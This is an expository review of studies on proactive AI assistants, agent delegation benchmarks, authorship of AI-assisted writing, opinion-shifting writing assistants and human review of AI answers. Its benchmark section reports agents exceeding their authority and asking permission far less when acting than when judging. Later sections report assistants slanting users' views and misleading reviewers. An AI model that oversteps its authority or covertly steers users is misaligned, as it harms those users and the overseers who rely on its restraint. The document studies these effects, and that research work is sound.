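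The experiment also shows how hard it is to estimate p from behaviour. The designers had treated a long pause as a sign that the programmer had attention to spare, but participants said they were often thinking hard then. Some wrote notes to themselves as code comments, which the assistant treated as instructions. The assistant did better when it intervened after a clear event. Participants engaged with 73 per cent of interventions that followed a change to several lines, and with 67 per cent of those after they had run the program.

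Some participants felt they were losing control or no longer understood the code. One said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Half came to rely on the assistant to some degree and became observers and reviewers. The study didn't test how well they reviewed, so it can't show whether their understanding had declined as much as some feared.

*Need Help?* (2024) compared how 65 students performed with an ordinary chat assistant and with one of three versions that offered suggestions unasked, using each for 20 minutes. The share of tests their code passed was about 12 to 18 per cent higher with unasked help. Two of the versions waited 20 seconds between suggestions and offered three at a time, and between 80 and 90 per cent of the students who used them preferred them to the ordinary chat. The third waited only 5 seconds and offered five at a time, and only 47 per cent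 preferred it. Yet it improved test results about as much as one of the other two, so a more annoying assistant isn't always less useful.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of initiative, because the ordinary chat couldn't see the students' code and the other versions could. One student complained that the chat was useless because it lacked context. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from seeing the code, and a chat assistant that could read the code but waited for a question might have done just as well.

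Professional developers also seem to prefer help at natural breaks. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 of them for five days doing their own work in an editor made by JetBrains, where some of the researchers are based. The assistant made 229 unasked offers to improve code quality. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of the offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62 per cent of those made in the middle of a task, such as after they had turned down an AI edit. Under the rule, a recent refusal is evidence that p is low, or at least that another offer will be unwelcome.

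In Kuo and colleagues' study, developers took 45 seconds on average to interpret a suggestion they hadn't asked for and 101 seconds to interpret an answer they had requested. Pu and colleagues found a similar gap, about 19 seconds versus 35. Kuo and colleagues take the difference as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. That may be true, but people also tend to ask about things they find difficult, and those answers should take longer to read. The shorter times could also mean that developers checked the unrequested suggestions less carefully. Neither study planted wrong suggestions to see whether participants would catch them, so neither can separate these explanations.

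### Timing apart from content

In most of these experiments, assistants that speak first also differ in what they say. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, kept the content the same by using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a crowded grid to free a red one. The AI always calculated the shortest solution from the current position and played as many moves of that solution as the participant had chosen to receive.

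The 66 participants were split into three equal groups. One had no help, and another could press a button for help at any time. The third set a timer before seeing each puzzle, choosing how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Everyone started each puzzle with $3, lost a cent per second and paid five cents for each AI move. What remained counted towards a bonus, so people had a reason to consider whether help was worth having.

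Progress on the puzzles was similar in all three groups. The two assisted groups also used similar amounts of help, averaging 24 AI moves with the button and 21 with the timer in each puzzle where they used any. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, against 4.1 in the button group, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got.

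That result is weak evidence that people prefer the timer. The researchers ran many comparisons, and the form of help may have influenced how much of it people used, which makes the adjustment hard to interpret. With 22 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in performance. Its more useful finding may be that people who had set a rule in advance spent longer on the problem before getting help. The timer group had been idle for 7.3 seconds on average when help arrived, while the button group asked after 4.7 seconds. The timer group didn't solve more puzzles, though.

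The timer also avoids the difficulty that Pu and colleagues had, because although a pause is still ambiguous, the user has decided in advance what it should mean. But the experiment couldn't test judgement, because the AI's moves were always correct. Several participants thought some of them were random or pointless, and a few suspected the AI of choosing badly on purpose.

### Do agents ask before they act?

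An AI agent that can delete files or send messages is in the high-penalty version of the example, where a wrong action scores −3. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether agents respond to that difference in penalty. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

Needing information and needing permission are separate reasons to ask. An agent that finds two files called "final report" needs to know which one the user means. An agent about to delete a file permanently may have all the relevant information and still need approval. Horvitz's rule handles both cases through p and the utilities, but a high probability that the user would approve is not the same as the user's approval.

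The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one respect. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a picture to the bin, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Under the expected-utility rule, the agent should need more certainty before deleting it permanently.

Ten models responded to such changes unevenly. When an action became irreversible, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. When the stakes rose, it fell by 0 to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human judges more often than any other model, yet its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and certain phrases. It agreed with the judges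 more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Agreement with human judges is therefore a poor test of whether a model responds to the right features.

Every model also asked the user less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. The test turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and a way to ask was always available. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of cases when judging, but in only 4.2 per cent when acting. An organisation that tests an agent by describing situations and asking what it would do could therefore greatly overestimate the agent's caution.

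The cause of the drop is unclear. In the tool tasks, the models didn't see the proposed action and the instructions never mentioned permission. A model that chooses its own action may also choose a safer one that needs no approval. The benchmark has other weaknesses as a measure:

- Equivalent ways of asking the same question changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.
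- In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed.
- The scenarios are invented, and the human judges were three computer science students.

An assistant that asks less often does not necessarily do more harm. Pochampally points to a separate benchmark, AuthorizationBench, for evidence on harm. Agents in that benchmark exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first.

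The kind of question an agent asks also matters. In 227 cases where a model stopped to ask a question, the researchers replied with a fixed approval. The model went on to act after 117 of the 120 simple requests for permission. The other 107 questions offered an alternative, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for information, and approval often failed to settle them. The model acted after only a third of the timing questions. A user who answers "yes" to "Shall I send this now or wait until Monday?" has not chosen between the two.

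Models did much better when given a written rule. Three of them applied explicit policies with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, and their few errors were all unnecessary questions. A user who tells an agent to ask before every permanent deletion can therefore expect it to comply in simple cases like these. Rules for less clear-cut cases are harder to write. The three human judges disagreed with one another on almost half of the scenarios, so even a careful assistant would sometimes ask or act when a particular user wanted the opposite.

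## Who is the author of text written with AI suggestions?

Some writing assistants show each suggestion in grey and add it only when the writer presses a key. Approving every suggestion isn't enough to keep the writer in charge or to settle who wrote the text. People who work this way often report that the text doesn't feel like theirs, and in several experiments they ended up with opinions closer to those expressed in the suggestions.

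"Author" can mean three things here. Felt authorship is a person's sense that a text is their own. Declared authorship is whose name they put on it. The third sense is whether the text expresses what they think. A company director who signs a condolence letter that an AI drafted declares herself its author and may agree with every word, but she may not feel that she wrote it. A student in a debating contest, by contrast, can write every line of a speech without believing any of it.

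### Does the text feel like one's own?

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of how the size of AI suggestions matters. The researchers recruited 131 people through a US university's health system, which gave them access to staff and patients, and asked each person to write three argumentative pieces of at least 250 words. Participants wrote one piece alone, one with an assistant that suggested the next sentence and one with an assistant that suggested the next paragraph. In both assisted tasks, they had to press a key to get help and then saw up to five options, so the experiment varied how much text was suggested at once but not who started the exchange.

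When people wrote alone, they rated their sense of ownership of the text at about 19 on average, on a scale from 1 to 20. Ownership fell by 3.66 points with sentence suggestions and by 5.65 with paragraph suggestions. Yet independent raters scored the paragraph-assisted texts highest, 0.18 points above the unassisted ones on a seven-point scale, and put the sentence-assisted texts 0.29 points below the unassisted ones. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that suggested sentences interrupt a writer's thinking, while a suggested paragraph gives the writer a structure to work with.

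The order of the tasks weakens the comparison between sentence and paragraph suggestions. Two of the three groups received paragraph suggestions right after sentence suggestions. Nobody went directly from paragraphs to sentences, so practice with the tool may have affected the paragraph results more.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) kept each AI suggestion to a single sentence. Their 176 participants, recruited online, wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a style coach. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Because each condition used a different type of document, part of the difference may come from the documents themselves.

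Zhang and colleagues did randomise one feature. Half the participants gave the assistant a sample of their earlier writing to imitate. They rated their ownership 0.43 points higher, even though the AI's share of their final text was about five percentage points above the usual share of roughly 30 per cent. This is a good reason not to use felt authorship as a measure of who did the writing.

The imitation may not explain the whole gain, because these participants had also provided their own work and may have expected a good match. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, controlled for that expectation. All 30 participants in their first study provided writing samples and were told that the AI had learned their style, but this was true for only half of them. Whether the AI had actually learned their style made no detectable difference to their sense of ownership,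 though with 15 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Draxler and colleagues asked each participant to produce four postcards from New York. Participants wrote one alone, edited up to 30 words of an AI postcard, chose one of three AI postcards and accepted another unchanged. They then marked whom each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI". The method had a very large effect on the answers (partial eta squared of 0.67), with all three kinds of AI postcard placed much closer to "AI" than the one participants wrote alone. The three did not differ detectably from one another, even though participants felt more in control when they could edit than when they could only choose.

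Even if small edits to a finished text add little to a writer's sense of ownership, a larger contribution beforehand may help. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied the minimum prompt length while keeping the AI's output at 150 to 200 words. Each of 31 participants produced four short stories, one without AI and three from prompts of at least 3, 50 and 150 words. Average ownership on a seven-point scale was 1.80 with the 3-word minimum, 3.90 with 50 words, 4.57 with 150 words and 6.29 without AI.

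In the 150-word condition, participants typed about 160 words to get a story of roughly the same length. They still felt much less ownership than when their own words appeared unchanged. In a second experiment with even longer prompts, ownership levelled off once the prompt was 75 to 100 per cent as long as the story. Longer prompts took more thought and also produced stories that were closer to the prompt, so the experiments can't separate the effect of effort from the effect of recognising one's own ideas.

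Few people would use a tool that requires 150-word prompts, so Joshi and Vogel also tried a submit button that users had to hold down for longer if their prompt was short. People wrote longer prompts when the maximum delay was 20 or 60 seconds. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) also links longer prompts to a stronger sense of owning the story.

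People's sense of authorship may also depend on who writes first. In *PEERPEN* (2026), Kim, Gong and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used a tool for answering distressed posts in a copy of a Reddit forum. The tool could generate a reply or suggest improvements to an existing one. Some participants who started from a generated draft felt they were cleaning up after the AI, and one said it would have been better to write first and let the tool tidy up. Another, who felt the work was split about evenly, was most comfortable writing first and then asking for improvements. Kim and colleagues infer that the order of the contributions matters more than how much the person and the AI each contribute.

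That inference rests on a few remarks, and order wasn't the only difference between the two buttons. The first delivered a whole reply, while the second offered separate changes that the user could accept one at a time. Joshi and Vogel's results also suggest that writing first isn't enough, because their participants wrote a full-length prompt before the AI wrote anything and still lost much of their sense of ownership.

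These studies used different scales, but dividing each loss by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison with writing alone.

| What the AI supplied at one time | Study | Loss of felt ownership, as a share of the scale | Did the researchers randomise grain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Zhang and colleagues | 14 to 17% | No |
| One sentence | Dhillon and colleagues | 19% | Yes |
| One paragraph | Dhillon and colleagues | 30% | Yes |
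| A whole story, from a prompt of 150 words or more | Joshi and Vogel | 29% | No |
| A whole story, from a prompt of 50 words or more | Joshi and Vogel | 40% | No |
| A whole story, from a prompt of 3 words or more | Joshi and Vogel | 75% | No |

The loss is generally larger when the AI helps with larger units of text. But the loss for a whole story ranges from 29 to 75 per cent depending on what the writer contributed, so the writer's contribution seems to matter at least as much as the size of the unit.

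### When people have to act on the text

A weak sense of ownership matters little for a postcard. It may matter more for program code, a student's essay or a doctor's reply to a patient, and still more for a text that is useful only if its owner acts on it.

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested this with personal goals. They asked 470 US adults to write a reflection on the past year and randomly divided them into two groups. One group wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing. The experiment randomised who wrote the goals, but it did not vary how much text the AI supplied at a time.

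The AI's goals scored 4.69 out of 5 for being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, while people's own goals scored 3.70. But participants rated their ownership of the AI's goals at 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for goals they had written themselves, a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. They also felt less committed to the AI's goals, by 1.19 standard deviations. Among the 332 people who returned two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those with AI-written goals.

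Chi and colleagues conclude that AI authorship weakens motivation by weakening the feeling of ownership. In their statistical model, ownership at the first session accounted for 32 per cent of the effect of AI authorship on whether people later took action. However, they randomised authorship, not ownership, so something else could have lowered both ownership and action.

The AI may have chosen the wrong goals. It had only the reflection to work from, and participants rated its goals 4.92 out of 7 on the statement "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", compared with 6.30 for their own. People are unlikely to pursue a goal they don't want, whoever wrote it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting people choose their goals and using the AI only to word them. Participants also couldn't edit the AI's goals, so the result applies to delegating the whole task, not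 to getting help with a draft.

The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with low confidence in their general abilities than among those with high confidence. Chi and colleagues expect less confident people to be the most likely to seek such help. If they are, a goal-setting tool could do the most harm to the people who most want to use it.

### Who gets the credit?

People often put their names to text they don't feel they wrote. Draxler and colleagues asked participants to publish their postcards on a blog-style website with an empty field for the author. For each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI, although most thought the text should belong to the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

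Their second study suggests that the form influences what people declare. In it, 96 new participants chose from a list of possible authors that included "AI", and 71 of them named the AI. The studies differed in other ways, so the list may not account for the whole increase from about a fifth to about three-quarters. But some people probably enter their own name in an empty field out of habit, without intending to hide anything.

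The same participants also published a postcard that they believed a person called Sasha had written for them, and 79 credited Sasha. All the texts actually came from the same set of AI postcards. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often than the human, but the test statistic they give is larger than a gap of eight people could produce, so it is safer to treat the two rates as similar. Participants felt the postcard was slightly more their own when they thought an AI had written it.

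Some participants defended not crediting the AI by comparing it to a word processor or pointing out that human ghostwriters often go uncredited. Others thought readers deserved to know. The medical journal editors' criteria, which Draxler and colleagues summarise, require an author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. A person who accepts a complete AI draft unread can formally approve it and take responsibility for it, but has not drafted or critically revised it. A statement that "AI assisted with this text" doesn't help readers much, because it applies whether the AI completed a word or a whole letter.

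Credit matters most when readers treat a text as evidence of effort or care. Several of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed said that a supportive message would mean less to them if they learned that an AI wrote it, even if the words were good. They also expected what the researchers call authorship spillover, where people who know that a forum offers such a tool may start to doubt even messages written without it. Fifteen people's predictions can't establish that this happens, but if it does, honest labelling of AI-written messages will not fully protect other writers from suspicion.

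### Whose views does the text express?

A person may claim a text and feel that it is theirs without noticing that an AI assistant has influenced its argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Five hundred independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts, and the writers then answered a survey about their own views.

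*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. The experiment covered one topic on which many people have mixed feelings, and it measured opinions soon after the writing, so it doesn't show how firmly people held their new views or how long those views lasted.

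Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended the work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the shift occurred across topics and political leanings, and that biased suggestions moved opinions more than pre-written arguments did. New information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Naaman worked on both the 2023 and the later research, so a replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the case.

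Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers warned participants about the AI's bias, some before they wrote and some afterwards, but their attitudes still shifted. Participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed.

### How someone can approve every word and still be steered

A person could read each suggestion, reject the bad ones and still make a case they would not have made alone. Suppose a teacher is writing about whether schools should keep standardised tests. She knows four good arguments for keeping them and four against, and thinks the two sides are balanced. By herself, she would probably mention two of each.

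Suppose a writer is discussing a set of tests, and her AI assistant suggests only arguments in favour of them. She rejects one as false, accepts three that she believes, and adds one objection of her own. She agrees with every sentence, but the paragraph now has three arguments for the tests and one against. Being able to refuse suggestions gives her no control over which arguments the assistant raises. To balance the paragraph, she would have to notice what was missing and supply it herself. This resembles the errors of omission that people make with other automated aids, except that here no individual suggestion has to be wrong.

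A colleague who thinks the tests do more harm than good might accept the same three sentences, because she also believes that tests have some benefits. If both teachers produce nearly the same paragraph, it no longer reflects the difference between their views, and so falls short of the tracking condition for meaningful human control. The correction rate would not reveal this, because there is no false sentence to correct. An observer would need to know what each teacher would have written without help.

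The paragraph may then influence the teacher's own opinion. If someone asks her about testing ten minutes later, the arguments she has just written will come to mind first. According to Digital Watch, the researchers attribute the change in attitudes to users writing the biased views themselves, since earlier psychology research found that expressing a view can change what people believe. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes an earlier step, in which inline suggestions draw writers' attention while they are still forming ideas, and writers then develop the suggested idea instead of returning to their own. The study observed how people write and did not test cause and effect, but it offers a plausible reason why general warnings fail. A writer who knows that the assistant is biased may still find nothing to reject in a reasonable-looking sentence.

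### Assistants that nobody set up to persuade

Most commercial assistants don't have deliberately slanted instructions, but they can still change how a writer comes across. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,501 UK adults to score their agreement with three political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph about each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the score, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

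Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones were written with AI. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. They also took them to be better educated and richer. The writers were happy to seem clearer, but most did not want to appear more extreme, even though they had approved paragraphs that had this effect.

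This comparison is between two texts, neither of which perfectly records what the writer thinks. Someone with strong views but little writing skill might sound milder than they are, and the AI's version could then be more accurate. About half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Readers' ratings can't show whether they were right or were responding to the better prose.

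How much the writer gave the AI made a clear difference, and for this comparison Röttger and colleagues did assign the input at random. Averaged over 20 qualities, the AI changed readers' impressions by 10.5 points when it had only the agreement score and by 10.2 when it had a list of reasons. When it had the writer's own paragraph, it changed them by 6.0 points if asked to "improve" the text and by 4.8 if asked to "rewrite" it. These results support the idea that writing first keeps a text closer to its writer better than the PeerPen interviews do, though much of the change remained.

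Warnings did not help here either. In a second study with 669 writers, some saw a notice before they edited and again before they chose a version. The most specific notice said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a notice did not edit more than those who saw none, and their preference for the AI's text was not significantly weaker. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. Röttger and colleagues had more success with a trained scoring model that steered the AI away from distorted versions, but users then accepted the AI's text less often. A company that judges its assistant by how often users accept its text would therefore have a reason not to adopt this remedy.

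### Does everyone start to sound alike?

Röttger and colleagues also found that AI assistance made writers harder to tell apart. Readers' impressions varied less across the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 qualities they judged. This happened partly because the AI changed weaker writing more. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked at the tenth percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points with AI assistance, while those at the ninetieth gained 2.6.

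An unconfident writer may welcome suggestions that make a text sound more confident, but they remove information for someone who has to read hundreds of such texts. A member of parliament who receives 500 letters about a new road can normally tell which residents are certain and which have doubts. If an assistant makes nearly all the letters sound confident, they give a misleading picture of local opinion, even though every sender approved their own letter.

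Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar convergence in cover letters. Without a sample of the person's writing, the assistant tended to offer stock phrases about using one's expertise and sharing the company's vision. When it had a sample, its suggestions kept more of the writer's formality and rhythm. Imitating individual style may therefore protect variety in wording, but not necessarily in argument. An assistant could still suggest the same reason for opposing the road to all 500 residents, worded in each resident's style.

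The political study involved only UK adults, so it shows convergence within one country. To test whether assistants also draw writers from different cultures towards one style, a study would need to compare people in several countries on topics they usually write about differently.

### Don't human editors and templates do the same?

People have long had help with writing. Speechwriters draft politicians' speeches, newspaper editors cut hesitant phrases, and complaint-letter templates make thousands of customers sound the same. If the people who sign these texts still count as their authors, it may seem unfair to hold AI suggestions to a higher standard.

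This reply is partly right. Röttger and colleagues did not compare the AI with a human editor. A good editor would also make many writers seem clearer, more confident and better educated, so some of the change they measured may be the ordinary effect of competent editing. A weak sense of authorship isn't peculiar to AI either, since Draxler and colleagues' participants felt even less ownership of a postcard when they believed a person had written it.

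Templates are a less convincing comparison. A customer can read the whole template before starting and see what it leaves out, and it doesn't change as the customer types. An assistant's suggestions appear one at a time, fitted to the sentence in progress, so the writer never sees the full set and has a harder time noticing a consistent slant.

Human editors also differ from one another. If 500 people each ask a friend to look over a letter, some friends will make it bolder and others more cautious, so their effects will partly cancel out. Röttger and colleagues found much less variety among AI models. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly all the qualities measured on a scale, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions. The small shifts therefore add up across a population, and a writer who dislikes one assistant's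 slant can't rely on another company's product to remove it.

A human editor can also usually explain a change. If an editor deletes the only objection from the teacher's paragraph, the teacher can ask why, and the editor has to defend the decision. An AI assistant's suggestions may have a slant that nobody chose and that neither the writer nor the developer knows about. Tracing, as described in the earlier account of control, would then fail because no one understands the influence well enough to answer for it.

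A biased human editor could steer a writer just as effectively as a biased AI, and the writer might be no better at noticing. The problem is therefore older than AI, which is a reason to take both kinds of influence seriously. To find out whether AI makes it worse for the individual writer, researchers could give all participants the same slanted suggestions but tell half of them that a human editor wrote the suggestions. Draxler and colleagues used this design to study who gets credit for postcards, and it would work equally well for studying opinions.

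## How can one tell whether a human check adds anything?

Many of the judgements that people make with AI have a right answer, so researchers can count how often a person catches the AI's mistakes. Studies more often report only the share of questions that people get right with the AI's help, and that figure can't show whether the human check adds anything.

Whether a person can improve on an AI's answers depends on which questions the person gets right, not just how many. Suppose an AI answers 653 of 1,000 questions correctly and a person working alone answers 625 correctly. If the AI also got those 625 right, the person would correct none of its errors. But the 625 could instead include all 347 questions that the AI got wrong, in which case the person could improve on its answers.

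### Corrections and spoiled answers

To tell these two people apart, one has to sort the questions by who got them right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this with 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The 3,957 questions resembled the work of supervising AI systems. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, answered the same questions alone. Per 1,000 questions, the results were:

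| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

Shi and colleagues call the share of questions on which people are right and the AI is wrong the opportunity, here 12.7 per cent. The share on which people are wrong and the AI is right is the risk, here 15.5 per cent. The correction rate divides the opportunity by the AI's error rate:

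correction rate = 127 ÷ 347, or about 37 per cent

An organisation that always followed the people would gain the 127 and lose the 155, leaving 653 + 127 − 155 = 625 right answers. If it always knew whom to believe, it would keep the AI's 653 and add the 127, for a total of 780. The gain from perfect choice over the better of the two sources always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 127.

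The same sum works for a reviewer who sees the AI's answer and may change it:

right answers at the end = AI's right answers + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

A human check raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Correcting most of the AI's errors doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer who reversed every answer to a set of yes-or-no questions would correct all the errors but also make every correct answer wrong.

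The two sources' overall scores also don't show how far their mistakes overlap. If the mistakes had been unrelated, people and Sonnet would both have missed about 130 questions in 1,000 (37.5 per cent of 34.7 per cent). They both missed 220, probably because some questions were hard for everyone. Even so, a less accurate checker can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. People were less accurate overall than a second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight question sets.

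These numbers shouldn't be taken as typical. Shi and colleagues left out question sets that AI already answered well, because those offer little to correct. A stronger model would also leave fewer errors.

The 780 is also hard to reach. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on each side's confidence. Across 260 combinations of question set, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. One reason is that the AI can be consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, people had the right answer in 39 cases where Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer.

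### What happened when people saw the AI's suggestions

The people in that comparison had worked without help. Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of assisting them.

In the first method, Sonnet proposed its three most likely answers, each with a short argument, and the rater chose one. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that raters wouldn't simply choose the answer it had most confidence in. In the second method, Gemini split the question into smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts again or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

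Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with three candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with smaller questions. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with the candidate answers. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with the smaller questions. The table converts the published percentages into answers per 1,000, with small differences from rounding.

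| | Unaided people and Sonnet | People shown Sonnet's three answers | Unaided people and Gemini | People given Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right alone | 653 | 653 | 634 | 634 |
| AI errors that people got right | 127 | 71 | 132 | 80 |
| AI's right answers that people got wrong | 155 | 107 | 142 | 69 |
| People right | 625 | 617 | 625 | 645 |
| Right with perfect choice | 780 | 724 | 766 | 714 |

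With either kind of help, people agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the overall figure barely changed.

With the smaller questions, people did score slightly higher than Gemini alone, because they made far fewer mistakes on items Gemini had got right. That would be a modest success if every error did the same harm, but errors often differ in seriousness. On unsafe detailed plans for a household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and to 84.9 per cent with smaller questions, while it rose on safe plans.

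The records of what raters saw suggest how corrections disappeared. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, only 11 per cent of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one. With the second method, Gemini often left people little to do. On questions about cultures, it had already filled in answers to 96 per cent of the smaller questions.

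In one case, raters had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. All three unaided raters chose correctly. In another version, Gemini broke the question into parts, such as which reply showed more empathy, and filled in answers that favoured the other reply. All three raters who saw this version chose wrongly. The analysis they worked through looked careful, but it was mostly Gemini's overall preference split into parts.

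Shi and colleagues don't treat the comparison as causal. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed. Only 11 unaided people judged the household tasks, compared with 43 who were given the smaller questions. Each method also used a different model, and on two question sets the AI that supplied the benchmark answers could search the web while the assistants could not.

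*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a related pattern. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two leading answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. This supports the view that people follow such suggestions too readily, though it doesn't show that they corrected the AI less often.

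### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives firmer evidence that AI advice causes people to lose right answers, because its experiments were randomised. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model that the researchers chose because it got nearly all these questions wrong.

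In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people with it 6 per cent of the time. Among participants with no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Because the AI was almost always wrong, these figures are close to correction rates, and the fall resembles the one that Shi and colleagues observed. At least some people gave up answers they would have got right alone, rather than just guessing badly where they lacked knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

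Financial incentives helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those with access to the AI, the incentives reduced consultation from 5.3 questions out of six to 4.5 and raised correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent. The share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2 to 8 per cent, but people without AI who faced the same incentives declined 41 per cent. Results were much the same in another experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it.

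"I don't know" is a useful answer from a human reviewer. A loan officer who can't tell whether an applicant has settled a debt can ask for a letter confirming it or pass the file to a colleague. If the system's recommendation makes her feel that she knows, she won't do either.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant in the experiments was right far less often than most. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually good. A similar change in behaviour would also do less harm with a reliable assistant, because following its advice would be sensible.

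Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people notice a bad adviser only if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the truth after each conversation, they trusted a model with a perfect record 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and did no worse than the one that was always right. Many reviewers work without such feedback, and loan officers, for example, could follow a poor model for years without finding out.

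### Do experts do better?

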